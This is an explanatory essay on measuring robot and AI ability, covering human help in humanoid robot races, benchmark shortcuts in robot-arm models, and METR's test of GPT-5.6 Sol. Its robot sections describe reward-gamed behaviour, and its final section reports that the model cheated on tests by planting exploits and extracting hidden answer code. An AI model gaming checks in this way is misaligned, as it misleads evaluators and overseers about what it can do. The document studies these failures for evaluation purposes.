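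The rules were much less strict about who controlled the legs. Teams could use remote control or full autonomy, and both were scored the same way. According to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026), operators had to guide most of the robots throughout the race. Only six of the 20 teams finished. TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025) reported that the winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds and needed three battery changes.

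Teams could also replace the whole robot during the race for a penalty of ten minutes. Suppose a robot has 10 kilometres left and its overheating joints limit it to 6 kilometres an hour, so it needs another 100 minutes. A fresh robot running at 8 kilometres an hour needs 75 minutes, or 85 with the penalty, so the team saves 15 minutes by changing robots. The finishing time then depends on two robots and a well-organised crew, and doesn't show whether either robot could run a whole half-marathon.

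Accounts of the battery rule differ. The city's notice allowed battery changes and mentioned a penalty only for changing robots. CGTN's *New rules defined for world's 1st humanoid robot half-marathon* (2025), published two days before the race, added a penalty for changing batteries away from the supply station. Du (2025), in *World's first humanoid robot half-marathon held in Beijing*, wrote that every battery change carried a ten-minute penalty. Under that rule, Tiangong Ultra's three changes would have added half an hour, and a reader would need to know whether its published time included the penalty.

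### When 48:19 lost to 50:26

For the second race, in April 2026, the organisers made human help more expensive. Yang (2025), in *Stricter race rules planned for second robot half-marathon*, quotes Liang Liang, an official of the district that held the race, who called autonomy "the core goal of the competition". Remote-controlled and autonomous robots still competed in one ranking, but under the provisional formula in 孙, in *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, a report on the organisers' press conference, a robot's time for the ranking was

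*R* = *c* × *N* + *P*

where *N* is its net running time, *P* is its penalty time, and *c* is 1 for an autonomous robot and 1.2 for a remote-controlled one.

Operators had to stay in vehicles unless they had a pressing reason to get out, and teams could change robots at most twice. Changing a battery at an official station brought no penalty, but HK01's *直播* (2026) reported that a change anywhere else carried a penalty of five minutes the first time and ten the second. These fixed penalties matter most to fast robots, whereas the penalty for remote control grows with the running time, adding 10 minutes to a 50-minute run and 36 minutes to a three-hour run.

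The first robot over the line was a remote-controlled one from the Chinese phone maker Honor. It took 48 minutes 19 seconds, even though it fell about 100 metres from the finish, as ABC Color's *Robots humanoides rebajan casi dos horas tiempo del año pasado* (2026) reported. An autonomous Honor robot took 50 minutes 26 seconds. If neither had any penalty time, the formula gives

- 1.2 × 48:19 = 57:59 for the remote-controlled robot, and
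- 1 × 50:26 = 50:26 for the autonomous one.

The autonomous robot won because of the coefficient. With any coefficient below about 1.044, the remote-controlled robot would have won with the time it ran. With the coefficient that was used, it would have had to finish in less than about 42 minutes and 2 seconds to win. According to Michigan Public's *A humanoid robot sprints past the human half-marathon world record* (2026), the next two robots were also autonomous and took about 51 and 53 minutes, which put the remote-controlled robot behind them as well.

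The two robots were versions of the same model, so they also offer a rough comparison of autonomous and remote control. The autonomous robot took 4.4% longer, far less than the 20% that the rule adds for remote control. Different teams entered the robots, and the remote-controlled one lost time when it fell, but the comparison suggests that the coefficient was more an incentive than an estimate of how much an operator helps. Liang similarly said in ECNS's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) that it was meant to encourage research on autonomous navigation.

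About 40% of the teams chose autonomous navigation. Some may have done so because of the coefficient, and others because their software had improved since the previous year. A team whose robot could find its own way might still have preferred an operator if that made the robot more than a sixth faster, so the choice did not depend only on ability.

Reports disagreed about which robot fell because the robots shared a model name, "Shandian" (Chinese for "lightning"), which English-language reports gave as Flash or Lightning. ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026) reported that the winner fell and finished after "adjustments by staff". ABC Color and HK01 both reported that the remote-controlled robot fell, which is probably right.

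The difference matters because an "autonomous" run could include human help. According to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc*, a Vietnamese report on the rules, people could, with a referee's approval, change the battery, bring in a substitute robot or help a robot that could not recover from a fall. An autonomous robot could therefore fall, be put back on its feet by staff and still keep its coefficient of 1. In household contests such as RoboCup@Home, robots usually lose points for this kind of help.

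### The World Humanoid Robot Games

The same problem came up over shorter distances at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2025. TVB News' *Robo-sprinters' showdown at World Humanoid Games in Beijing* (2025) reported that Lingyi's robot crossed the line first in the 100 metres, in 22.08 seconds, but received only silver because a person had controlled it. Wang's *Guangdong humanoid robots sprint to victory at Beijing world games* (2025) reported that the gold went to Tiangong, the only fully autonomous competitor, with a time of 21.5 seconds.

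If both reports are right and the robots started together, the robot took more than 22.08 seconds, so 21.5 seconds must be an adjusted time. For example, a hypothetical autonomy coefficient of 0.8 would turn a run of 26.9 seconds into 21.5. A year later, Beijing News' *机器人中短跑一年内全面超越人类* (2026) compared that 21.50 with the new best of 9.32 seconds to show how much faster robots had become. Robots had clearly become faster, but the comparison may be between an adjusted time and a measured one.

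At least one team preferred speed to autonomy. A Unitree H1 won the 1,500 metres in 2025 in about six and a half minutes. Huanqiu (2025) quotes Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, as saying that the H1 could also run without a remote control, but that the company had used one to go faster. If he is right, the winning time measures the H1's speed but not its ability to steer itself, because the team chose not to try that.

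For the second Games, in August 2026, the organisers required autonomy in most track events. For contests based on practical work, such as hotel service, Global Times' *The 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games to start in Beijing in August* reported a weight of 1 for autonomous completion and 0.5 for remote control. If a task is all or nothing, a robot that succeeds by itself more than half the time will score higher on average than one with an operator who never fails. This is a much stronger incentive for autonomy than the half-marathon's coefficient.

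In the obstacle races, by contrast, the organisers removed the coefficient for the type of control. 阳 (2026), in *机器人“全自主”奔跑！世界人形机器人运动会再升级*, explains that they wanted to focus on whether a robot could reliably cross difficult ground. The operator's steering mattered less for this, as the wheels had at the DARPA finals.

Even in the autonomous races, people did some of the work. As Beijing News' *解码机器人赛跑* (2026) describes, the operator heard the starting gun and told the robot to go, so a false start was the operator's mistake. After the finish, officials prompted operators over an intercom to stop their robots by remote control. During the race, many robots found their way with a three-dimensional map of the stadium that they had made beforehand, whereas most autonomous robots in 2025 had used cameras to follow the white lines. A robot with such a map can run very accurately in that stadium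 without being able to run down a street it has never seen. Developers can similarly build software around an AI model to do part of the model's work.

It is less clear whether the rules required full autonomy in the 100 metres. As Global Times and Beijing News describe them, the exceptions to full autonomy could be the flat 100 metres and the 400-metre obstacle race, or only obstacle races over both distances. 阳's list of events upgraded to full autonomy includes the 400 metres, the 1,500 metres and the relay, but not the 100 metres. Tiangong Ultra may well have steered itself when it ran 9.32 seconds, since operators could no longer keep up with the robots on foot, but the time alone does not prove it.

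### What to publish with a finishing time

When a person and a robot share control, a finishing time is good evidence of what they can do together. It also shows that the robot's motors, joints and balance can sustain that speed, because the operator can't supply those by remote control. It says much less about whether the robot can choose a path, notice an obstacle or decide to slow down. To judge those abilities, a reader needs to know

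- the measured time, with any coefficient and penalties listed separately;
- which decisions a person made, including the start, the speed, the steering and the stop;
- every change of battery or robot and every time someone touched the robot, with the reason; and
- what the team prepared for that particular course, such as a map.

Much of this would be easy to publish. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), a judge in a golf cart accompanied every robot in the 2026 half-marathon and recorded rule violations, battery changes and penalties as they happened, while chips and pressure-sensitive mats recorded the times.

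A list of interventions can still understate what the operator contributed. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (2022) compared search-and-rescue robots with and without a human operator over 16 missions. Operators often prevented trouble, for instance by taking care when several robots started up together or by nudging a robot towards a safer path. They sometimes let the robots try a difficult passage and stepped in only if that failed. Nearly all the more dangerous incidents occurred in the autonomous runs, when nobody could intervene.

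When an operator steers a robot around a hole, the robot doesn't fall, so a record of falls won't show the operator's help. The most direct way to measure the operator's contribution is to run the same robot over the same course again without an operator, several times if possible, and publish the failed runs along with the finishing times.

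## Trained robots that pass the check without doing the task

In the contests, engineers decided which points their robots would go for. The developers of a trained robot instead supply a reward or a set of examples, and training produces behaviour that earns the reward or fits the examples. That behaviour can be a shortcut nobody planned, and the developers may not discover it until they watch the robot closely or move the objects in front of it.

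### A gripper in front of the camera

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots without a hand-written reward function. A person watches two clips of the robot, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that agree with these choices, and the robot learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can. People keep comparing clips of the robot's newest behaviour while it trains.

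The predictor treats the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 as

*P* = exp(*R*₁) ÷ (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If people pick each of two clips half the time, the predictor has to give both the same reward.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead moved its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. Training may have settled on this partly because a fake grasp that looks real earns the same reward as a real one, and hovering in the right place is easier to learn than closing fingers around something.

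OpenAI does not say how the researchers noticed, but a view from the side would have revealed the gap. They fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time. That assumption accounts for occasional slips, such as a contractor pressing the wrong key, but not for an illusion that fools everybody in the same way. More comparisons of footage from the same camera would not have helped either.

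Fresh comparisons did matter in another of their experiments, in which a program with access to the game's true score replaced the human evaluators. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. The predictor had learned only part of what makes play good. The program's comparisons were accurate, so comparing clips of the new behaviour could correct the predictor.

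### A brick turned upside down

The same year, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). Rewarding only a finished stack taught the arm nothing, because random movements rarely produce one, so they added partial credit. The arm earned 0.125 for bringing its fingers to the brick, 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 for stacking it.

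While designing these rewards, Popov and colleagues found that the arm sometimes turned the brick over instead of lifting it, because they had calculated the grasping reward from the wrong point on the brick. Krakovna and colleagues identify that point as the brick's bottom face, which is on top when the brick is upside down. Popov and colleagues show the behaviour in a video. Someone had to look at the arm to find it, since judging by the reward alone, the arm would have seemed to be learning to grasp.

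The direct fix is to measure from a different point. Krakovna and colleagues describe a fuller specification, which requires the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Popov and colleagues also found that they could do without partial credit by starting practice runs at various points along a successful run. The arm was then often close to finishing and could learn from only the reward for a completed stack, which gives no credit for an upside-down brick on the table.

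Partial credit caused another failure, in which the arm held on to the brick instead of stacking it because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. The arm collects its reward at each of 150 time steps. With 90 steps remaining, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step, or 22.5 in total. Letting go earns about 90 if the brick lands properly and nothing if it falls out of reach. Letting go therefore earns more on average only if the brick lands properly more than 25% of the time, which is unlikely early in training. RoboCup@Home teams faced a similar choice between cups and cutlery, but the arm's behavior came from training rather than an engineer's decision.

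The gripper and the flipped brick are clear cases of score gaming. Training kept each behaviour because it earned reward, even though the gripper was not holding the object and the flipped brick was not on top of the other one.

### What a pass means in LIBERO

Many newer robots learn mainly by imitating recorded demonstrations. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. Developers often test these models on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark from 2023 that *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls the "common currency" of the field.

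LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each, called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. In one Object task, the instruction is to pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket. A model usually tries each task 50 times, for 2,000 runs in all. A program marks each run as a pass if the objects reach the required state before time runs out, and as a fail otherwise.

This check is harder to game than the first version of the brick reward, because the soup has to end up in the basket. Its weakness is the choice of test scenes. Zhou and colleagues point out that each test task has the same instruction, background, objects and success check as a training task. Only the starting positions differ, by too little for people to see. A model can pass by learning which movement goes with which scene, without using the instruction. RoboCup@Home changes its tests every year partly to prevent such preparation,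 but a fixed benchmark gives developers the same tasks each time.

### Moving the soup

Zhou and colleagues tested three VLAs, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, on altered versions of the tasks. In one task, the robot had to put a bottle of salad dressing in the basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the robot reached for the place where it usually stood and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx", the robot still moved toward the salad dressing in almost the same way.

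These are illustrated examples, so they don't show how often such runs occur. The success rates are better evidence that the problem is widespread. All three models scored above 90% on the standard tasks. When the target was more than 0.2 of the simulator's distance units from its usual place, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, while π0.5 still succeeded in some runs up to about 0.4 units. In the Goal suite with moved objects, π0.5 succeeded in 38% of runs and the other two in none.

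Zhou and colleagues also tested a longer task that combined two familiar ones. The robot could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when one instruction called for both. This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the grasp at empty air, because a robot that understood both halves might still struggle with a longer task.

In a larger study, *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten models while varying the arrangement of objects, the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background and the image noise. The table gives the success rates of six models on the original tasks and under four of these changes.

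| Model | Original | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| π0-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 70.3% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 71.8% | 34.3% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.5% | 58.3% | 36.7% | 80.1% | 76.5% |

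UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT are two points apart on the original tasks but 55 points apart when the main camera is moved, a large difference that the standard score didn't show. One reason may be that OpenVLA-OFT also uses a camera on the robot's wrist. A version without the wrist camera scored 95.3% on the original tasks but only 16.8% after the main camera was moved.

The objects column combines two changes. Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene reduced success only slightly for several models, but moving the target reduced it a lot. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the target's usual position rather than what the target was.

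The models evidently used camera images to guide the arm, even if they relied on memory for where to send it. When Fei and colleagues blacked out all the camera images, success fell almost to zero. When they blacked out only the main view and left the wrist camera on, three models still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs. The robots were therefore not simply replaying a recording, and Zhou and colleagues' term "rote memorization" slightly overstates the case.

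Changes can also do more damage together than one would expect from their separate effects. If two changes act independently, the success rate under both should be

*s*(both) = *s*(first) × *s*(second) ÷ *s*(neither)

For OpenVLA-OFT, the table's figures for a moved camera and a changed arrangement of objects predict a success rate of 59.7 × 77.1 ÷ 97.1, or about 47%, when both change together. When Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on this model, with 2,000 trials each, the results were consistently lower than such predictions. In a new kitchen, the view, the lighting and the position of the soup all change together, so testing each change separately tends to make a robot look more dependable than it is.

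### When the instruction changes and the movement does not

Rewording the instruction caused the second-smallest average drop of the seven changes, 25.3 points. Some rewordings were quite hard. For example, "Push the plate to the front of the stove" became an instruction to propel "the flat surface used for holding food" towards the area for adjusting cooking heat. OpenVLA-OFT still passed 81.5% of the reworded tasks, which could mean that it understands language very well.

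Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate hardly changed in the Object suite and dropped significantly only in the Long suite, where the tasks have more steps. Good results on instructions with difficult wording are therefore weak evidence that the model understands them, since it could complete most of the tasks with no instruction.

They then told the robot to pick up a different object on the same table and changed the success check to match. The success rate fell almost to zero. In nearly all the runs they examined, the robot carried out the original task. For example, a robot that had learned to pick up the alphabet soup still picked it up when told to pick up the butter. In another scene, the robot picked up the butter when told to pick up the tomato sauce.

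Testing whether a robot is attempting the task it was given requires changing something that should change its behaviour, such as the target object. A robot that ignores language will fail when the target changes, but it can pass when the instruction is only reworded, because the correct movement stays the same. The test works best if the robot can already handle the new target, because otherwise a failure may only show that the new object is hard to grip.

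Looking at the failed runs also matters. A success rate near zero could mean that the robot genuinely attempted the task each time, reaching for the butter and dropping it. The recordings rule this out because they show the gripper going to the soup.

### Gaming, overfitting or unfamiliar input

Ordinary failure on unfamiliar input can explain many of the low scores. Fei and colleagues describe their changes as modest, but some moved the camera to twice its original distance and others rotated it around the scene by a large angle. A robot that has only seen the table from one place may try to grasp the soup and miss. Its earlier passes are still good evidence that it can grasp it from the usual viewpoint.

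That explanation does not work as well for the butter. The butter is the target of a training task in the Object suite, and the robot picks it up in that task's scene, so the object is familiar and the robot can grip it. When it picks up the soup instead, it does so because it has learned to choose its movement by the scene. This is overfitting, which means learning a rule that fits the training examples but fails elsewhere.

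One way to decide whether this is also gaming is to ask whether the behaviour would change under different scoring. The brick-flipping arm would have behaved differently if its designers had measured the brick's height correctly. A model that learns only from demonstrations does not receive LIBERO's points during training, so changing the points would not change its movements. They would change if the demonstrations were different, for example if the same scene sometimes came with an instruction to fetch the soup and sometimes the butter.

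RIPT-VLA is a partial exception. It starts from OpenVLA-OFT and adds reinforcement learning, with a reward for passing the task. Its scores are within about two points of OpenVLA-OFT's in every column of the table, although the added training could have taught it to exploit the check more or to do the tasks in a more general way. The similarity is not very surprising, because if the scene alone is enough to identify the target, a robot that reads the instruction and one that ignores it earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the first.

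Overfitting is therefore the better name for what most of these models do. In the original scene the robot does put the soup in the basket, whereas the gripper in front of the camera never held anything. The result is closer to a bypass, since the robot gets a pass for following an instruction it didn't use. A team that mounts a tray on its robot does so deliberately, but this kind of bypass can arise without anyone intending it. The LIBERO score is still reasonable evidence that a model can control an arm in a familiar scene, but a developer who presents it as evidence of language understanding is claiming too much.

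### Retraining, and the models of 2026

If demonstrations cause the problem, better ones should reduce it. Fei and colleagues collected more than 20,000 successful runs in altered scenes and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its score on LIBERO-Plus, their benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, rose from 67.9% to 79.5%.

Most of that gain came from types of changes that were also in the new training data. Success with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees. Fei and colleagues included no training runs with a different starting pose for the arm, and success under that change rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. Training on altered scenes can make a robot more useful, but it also makes the new test too similar to the training examples, as the old test was.

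By October 2026, several models were scoring much higher than those of 2025. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that passed 96.75% of standard LIBERO runs and, without further training, 80.03% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks, slightly more than Fei and colleagues achieved with their 20,000 extra runs. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 98.2% on the original tasks and 87.8% on LIBERO-Plus, including 96.2% when the arm starts from a different pose, where none of the ten models in 2025 managed more than about 50%. *ΔWAM*'s method does not by itself solve the problem of changed viewpoints or large rearrangements of objects.

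Given these results, the broad claim from 2025 that VLAs collapse when anything changes seems out of date. The results are weaker evidence that models follow instructions. ΔWAM's model scored 91.2% on the language tasks and RoboSeed's scored 83.86%, but those tasks reword the instruction without changing the target. OpenVLA-OFT's results showed that a model can do well on them while paying little attention to the words. *RoboSeed* cautions that its result does not demonstrate an understanding of all language variations.

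The total also depends on which changes a test includes. The best competing model in ΔWAM's LIBERO-Plus comparison was π0.5, at 85.7%, but Zhou and colleagues found that π0.5 succeeded in only 38% of runs when they moved the objects in the Goal suite. The two tests may have used differently trained versions of π0.5, but the gap is probably mainly because LIBERO-Plus spreads its tasks over seven kinds of change, some of them fairly harmless. However, Fei and colleagues removed tasks that all or most of their models could solve, so a LIBERO-Plus score may understate how well a robot copes with a random selection of such changes.

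LIBERO-PRO's results are easier to interpret in this respect if researchers publish them in full. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) describes a protocol with separate success rates for changes to the object, its position, the wording and the task itself. Only the task change gives the robot a different job. Each rate comes from 200 runs, so a 50% result has a margin of error of about 7 points.

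Sample size also limits comparisons on LIBERO-Plus. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample of the benchmark (1,506 tasks), with one run of each task. At a success rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 2 points, roughly the size of ΔWAM's lead over π0.5 on its own test. The paper makes better use of the sample by running pairs of models on the same tasks and counting those that only one model passed. In one pair, the paper's new method alone passed 71 of the tasks with a changed camera and the baseline alone passed 9, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to luck.

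### Unfinished chores in the BEHAVIOR Challenge

LIBERO gives no credit for an unfinished task. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition for simulated household robots, reports both partial and full success. It grew out of BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of 1,000 everyday activities. The benchmark's developers asked 1,461 people to rate, from 1 to 10, how much they wanted a robot to do an activity for them. *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) reports an average rating of 5.16.

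In the 2026 challenge, robots had 100 tasks, each with a time limit of 1.5 times the average time a person needed. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026), an account of the second-placed entry, explains the challenge's two measures of performance. The partial score, called the Q-score, reflects how many of a task's goal conditions the robot has met. The success rate counts only runs in which the robot met all of them.

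*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports both measures for three versions of another system, each tested on 1,000 runs. The last column below is calculated from the others, assuming a completed task counts as 1 in the Q-score.

| Version | Q-score | Full success | Tasks completed at least once | Average Q-score of failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 0.460 | 27.2% | 70 of 100 | 0.26 |
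| Several models | 0.604 | 40.6% | 80 of 100 | 0.33 |
| Complete system | 0.641 | 45.4% | 88 of 100 | 0.34 |

The complete system had a Q-score of 0.641 but finished the whole task in fewer than half of its runs. Successful runs contributed 0.454 to the score. The other 0.187 came from failed runs, in which the robot met about a third of the goal on average, equivalent to putting away one plate when the task was to put three in a cupboard.

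Nonetheless, the overall improvement from the first version to the last came from finished chores, not from more half-finished ones. The Q-score rose by 0.181 and the full success rate by 18.2 percentage points. Failed runs contributed almost the same amount to the Q-score in both versions.

The gap between the two measures doesn't show whether the robots were gaming the score. A robot that puts away one plate may have dropped the other two, run out of time or never reached for them. If the robot was trained, its developers may know no better than anyone else which of these happened. But the simulator tracks every object and joint, so the developers could count how often the gripper approached each plate and calculate an attempt rate without a referee.

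The number of tasks completed at least once also needs careful interpretation. The robot gets ten runs at each task, so one that succeeds 5% of the time has a 40% chance of completing a task at least once. The 12 tasks with no successes may still be possible for the complete system, since ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to about a quarter.

The developers produced the results for all three versions by running them on the public set of tasks. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* separates such results from the official ones, which come from private test scenes. The official results are better evidence because developers can't adjust a system to scenes they haven't seen. The paper also warns that some of its comparisons may be distorted because they cover only tasks with complete results, and that the simulator changed during the competition.

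### Comparing robots in other people's laboratories

Evaluators can also test robots in unfamiliar real-world scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) describes a network of evaluators at seven academic institutions who compared trained robot policies, the programs that turn what a robot senses into movements, in pairs. All the institutions used the same type of robot, DROID, but the organisers did not prescribe the tasks, rooms or locations. A policy that has memorised where the soup stands in one scene gains little from that in a laboratory with a different table and different objects.

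The network ran more than 600 pairwise evaluations of seven policies. Atreya and colleagues report that these evaluations ranked the policies more accurately than conventional testing at a single site. Pairwise comparison also suits blind evaluation, in which the judge does not know which policy is controlling the robot. Otherwise, a judge who expects a famous model to do well might score a clumsy grasp too leniently.

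However, 600 comparisons is a small sample for ranking seven policies. Seven policies make 21 pairs, so an even spread would give each pair about 29 comparisons. If evaluators preferred one policy in 60% of those, the two could still be equally good, because the margin of error is about 18 points. An overall ranking helps by using all the comparisons at once, but it may still put two policies of similar quality in the wrong order.

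A ranking also doesn't measure how well the robots perform. The best of seven policies might finish most of its tasks or hardly any, so someone who wants a robot for their home would also need to know its success rate. Evaluators may set different tasks, so two policies' success rates are comparable only if both were given the same ones.

Human judges can also be fooled, as the gripper in front of the camera showed. A person standing beside a real robot can walk around the table to check whether the robot is holding the cup, which OpenAI's evaluators could not do with a two-second clip. But if the instruction was to set the table, that person may still prefer a robot that neatly moves two cups to one that reaches for the fork and drops it, so the evaluator should also write down which objects each robot tried to pick up.

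## METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol: one model, three results

An AI agent working on a computer leaves a much fuller record than a robot in an arena. Testers can keep every command it gives, every file it opens and often the reasoning it writes down, so they can catch tricks that a referee or a camera would miss. They still have to decide how to score the runs that contain those tricks. When METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored such runs.

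### Measuring ability in human hours

The hours refer to the 50% time horizon, METR's best-known measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines it as how long people typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works. A model with a four-hour horizon might take ten minutes to finish a task that takes people four hours.

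METR first timed people with relevant expertise on two existing collections of tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and on 66 shorter ones. The length of a task is the average time of the people who succeeded or, if nobody did, a rougher estimate, as ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, explains. Models then try the same tasks, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from nearly 1 for very short tasks to nearly 0 for very long ones. One way to write it is

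*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

where *P* is the predicted chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Suppose a model has a horizon of four hours and *b* is 1. It should succeed in 80% of its tries at one-hour tasks and 20% of its tries at 16-hour tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also gives an 80% horizon, which for this model would be one hour.

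To place the curve, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how the estimates become less certain when the hard tasks run out. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Its estimate for the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, compared with about 13 times for Opus 4.6.

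METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, the version of its task suite introduced in January (METR, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more. At about eight runs per task, that gives about 40 runs for judging how a model handles work lasting several days.

### What METR found

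METR (2026) detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. METR defined cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

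This use of the word is broader than in a robot contest because it includes exploiting a bug even when no stated rule forbids it. Such a run is still reward hacking, and it is no better evidence that the model could write the program than a run that breaks a stated rule.

METR does not explain in its post how it found the cheating. It had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the text a reasoning model produces while it works. The year before, METR (2025) had caught many cases of cheating by using an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, so it may well have used a similar method here.

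The table gives the three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of the three results a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. By the same conversion, 11,400 hours is more than five years.

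The first estimate alone would place GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, as Transformer does, while the last would imply that OpenAI had made an enormous leap. METR concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion is probably right, but OpenAI supplied those scores, and an argument from the trend would count against any surprising result, even a correct one. OpenAI also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

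### Ten runs and three pass rates

An invented example illustrates the effect of the three treatments. A model makes ten runs on tasks of similar length. It succeeds without cheating in four, fails without cheating in three, and passes by cheating in three.

- If the cheats count as failures, it passes 4 of 10 runs, or 40%.
- If the tester discards them, it passes 4 of 7, or 57%.
- If they count as successes, it passes 7 of 10, or 70%.

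All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The model does the task as intended under these instructions 40% of the time, and this figure matters most to someone who wants to give it work and rely on the result. The scorer awards a pass 70% of the time, which is how good the model would look to someone who never read a transcript. When the model doesn't cheat, it succeeds 57% of the time. This corresponds to the conditional success rate used earlier for robots.

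People often want to know something else, namely how often the model could solve these tasks if it had no way to cheat. Let *q* be the share of the three cheating runs that it would have solved honestly. Its ability is then

(4 + 3*q*) ÷ 10

The answer is 40% if the model could have solved none of the tasks it cheated on (*q* = 0) and 70% if it could have solved all of them (*q* = 1). Discarding the cheated runs gives the right answer only if *q* is 4/7, the success rate in the honest runs.

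That assumption is fair if the opportunities to cheat are unrelated to difficulty, for instance if someone left the answers in a few test environments at random. But if the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, the tester would be discarding tasks it would have failed, and the 57% would overstate its ability by 17 points. Counting cheats as failures can instead understate the model's ability, because it may take a shortcut on a task it could easily have done.

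A tester can estimate *q* by closing the loopholes and running the same tasks again. METR doesn't mention any such reruns in its post. Reruns would take time, because each loophole needs a separate fix and the model may find another.

METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task can also influence how often a model cheats. If a clearer instruction turned the three cheats into honest attempts and two of them succeeded, the pass rate under METR's standard method would rise from 40% to 60% with no change in the model's ability.

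### From pass rates to hours

The curve enlarges the gap between success rates of 40% and 70%, so they can produce horizons as far apart as 11 hours and 270. If all ten runs were on ten-hour tasks and *b* is 1, the horizon is ten hours multiplied by the ratio of successes to failures. If *b* is 0.5, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and the horizon is ten hours multiplied by the square of that ratio.

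| Cheating runs | Successes ÷ failures | Horizon if *b* = 1 | Horizon if *b* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 4 ÷ 6 | 6.7 hours | 4.4 hours |
| Discarded | 4 ÷ 3 | 13.3 hours | 17.8 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 ÷ 3 | 23.3 hours | 54.4 hours |

With the flatter curve, the same ten runs give horizons that differ by a factor of 12, compared with a factor of about 24 between METR's highest and lowest estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol.

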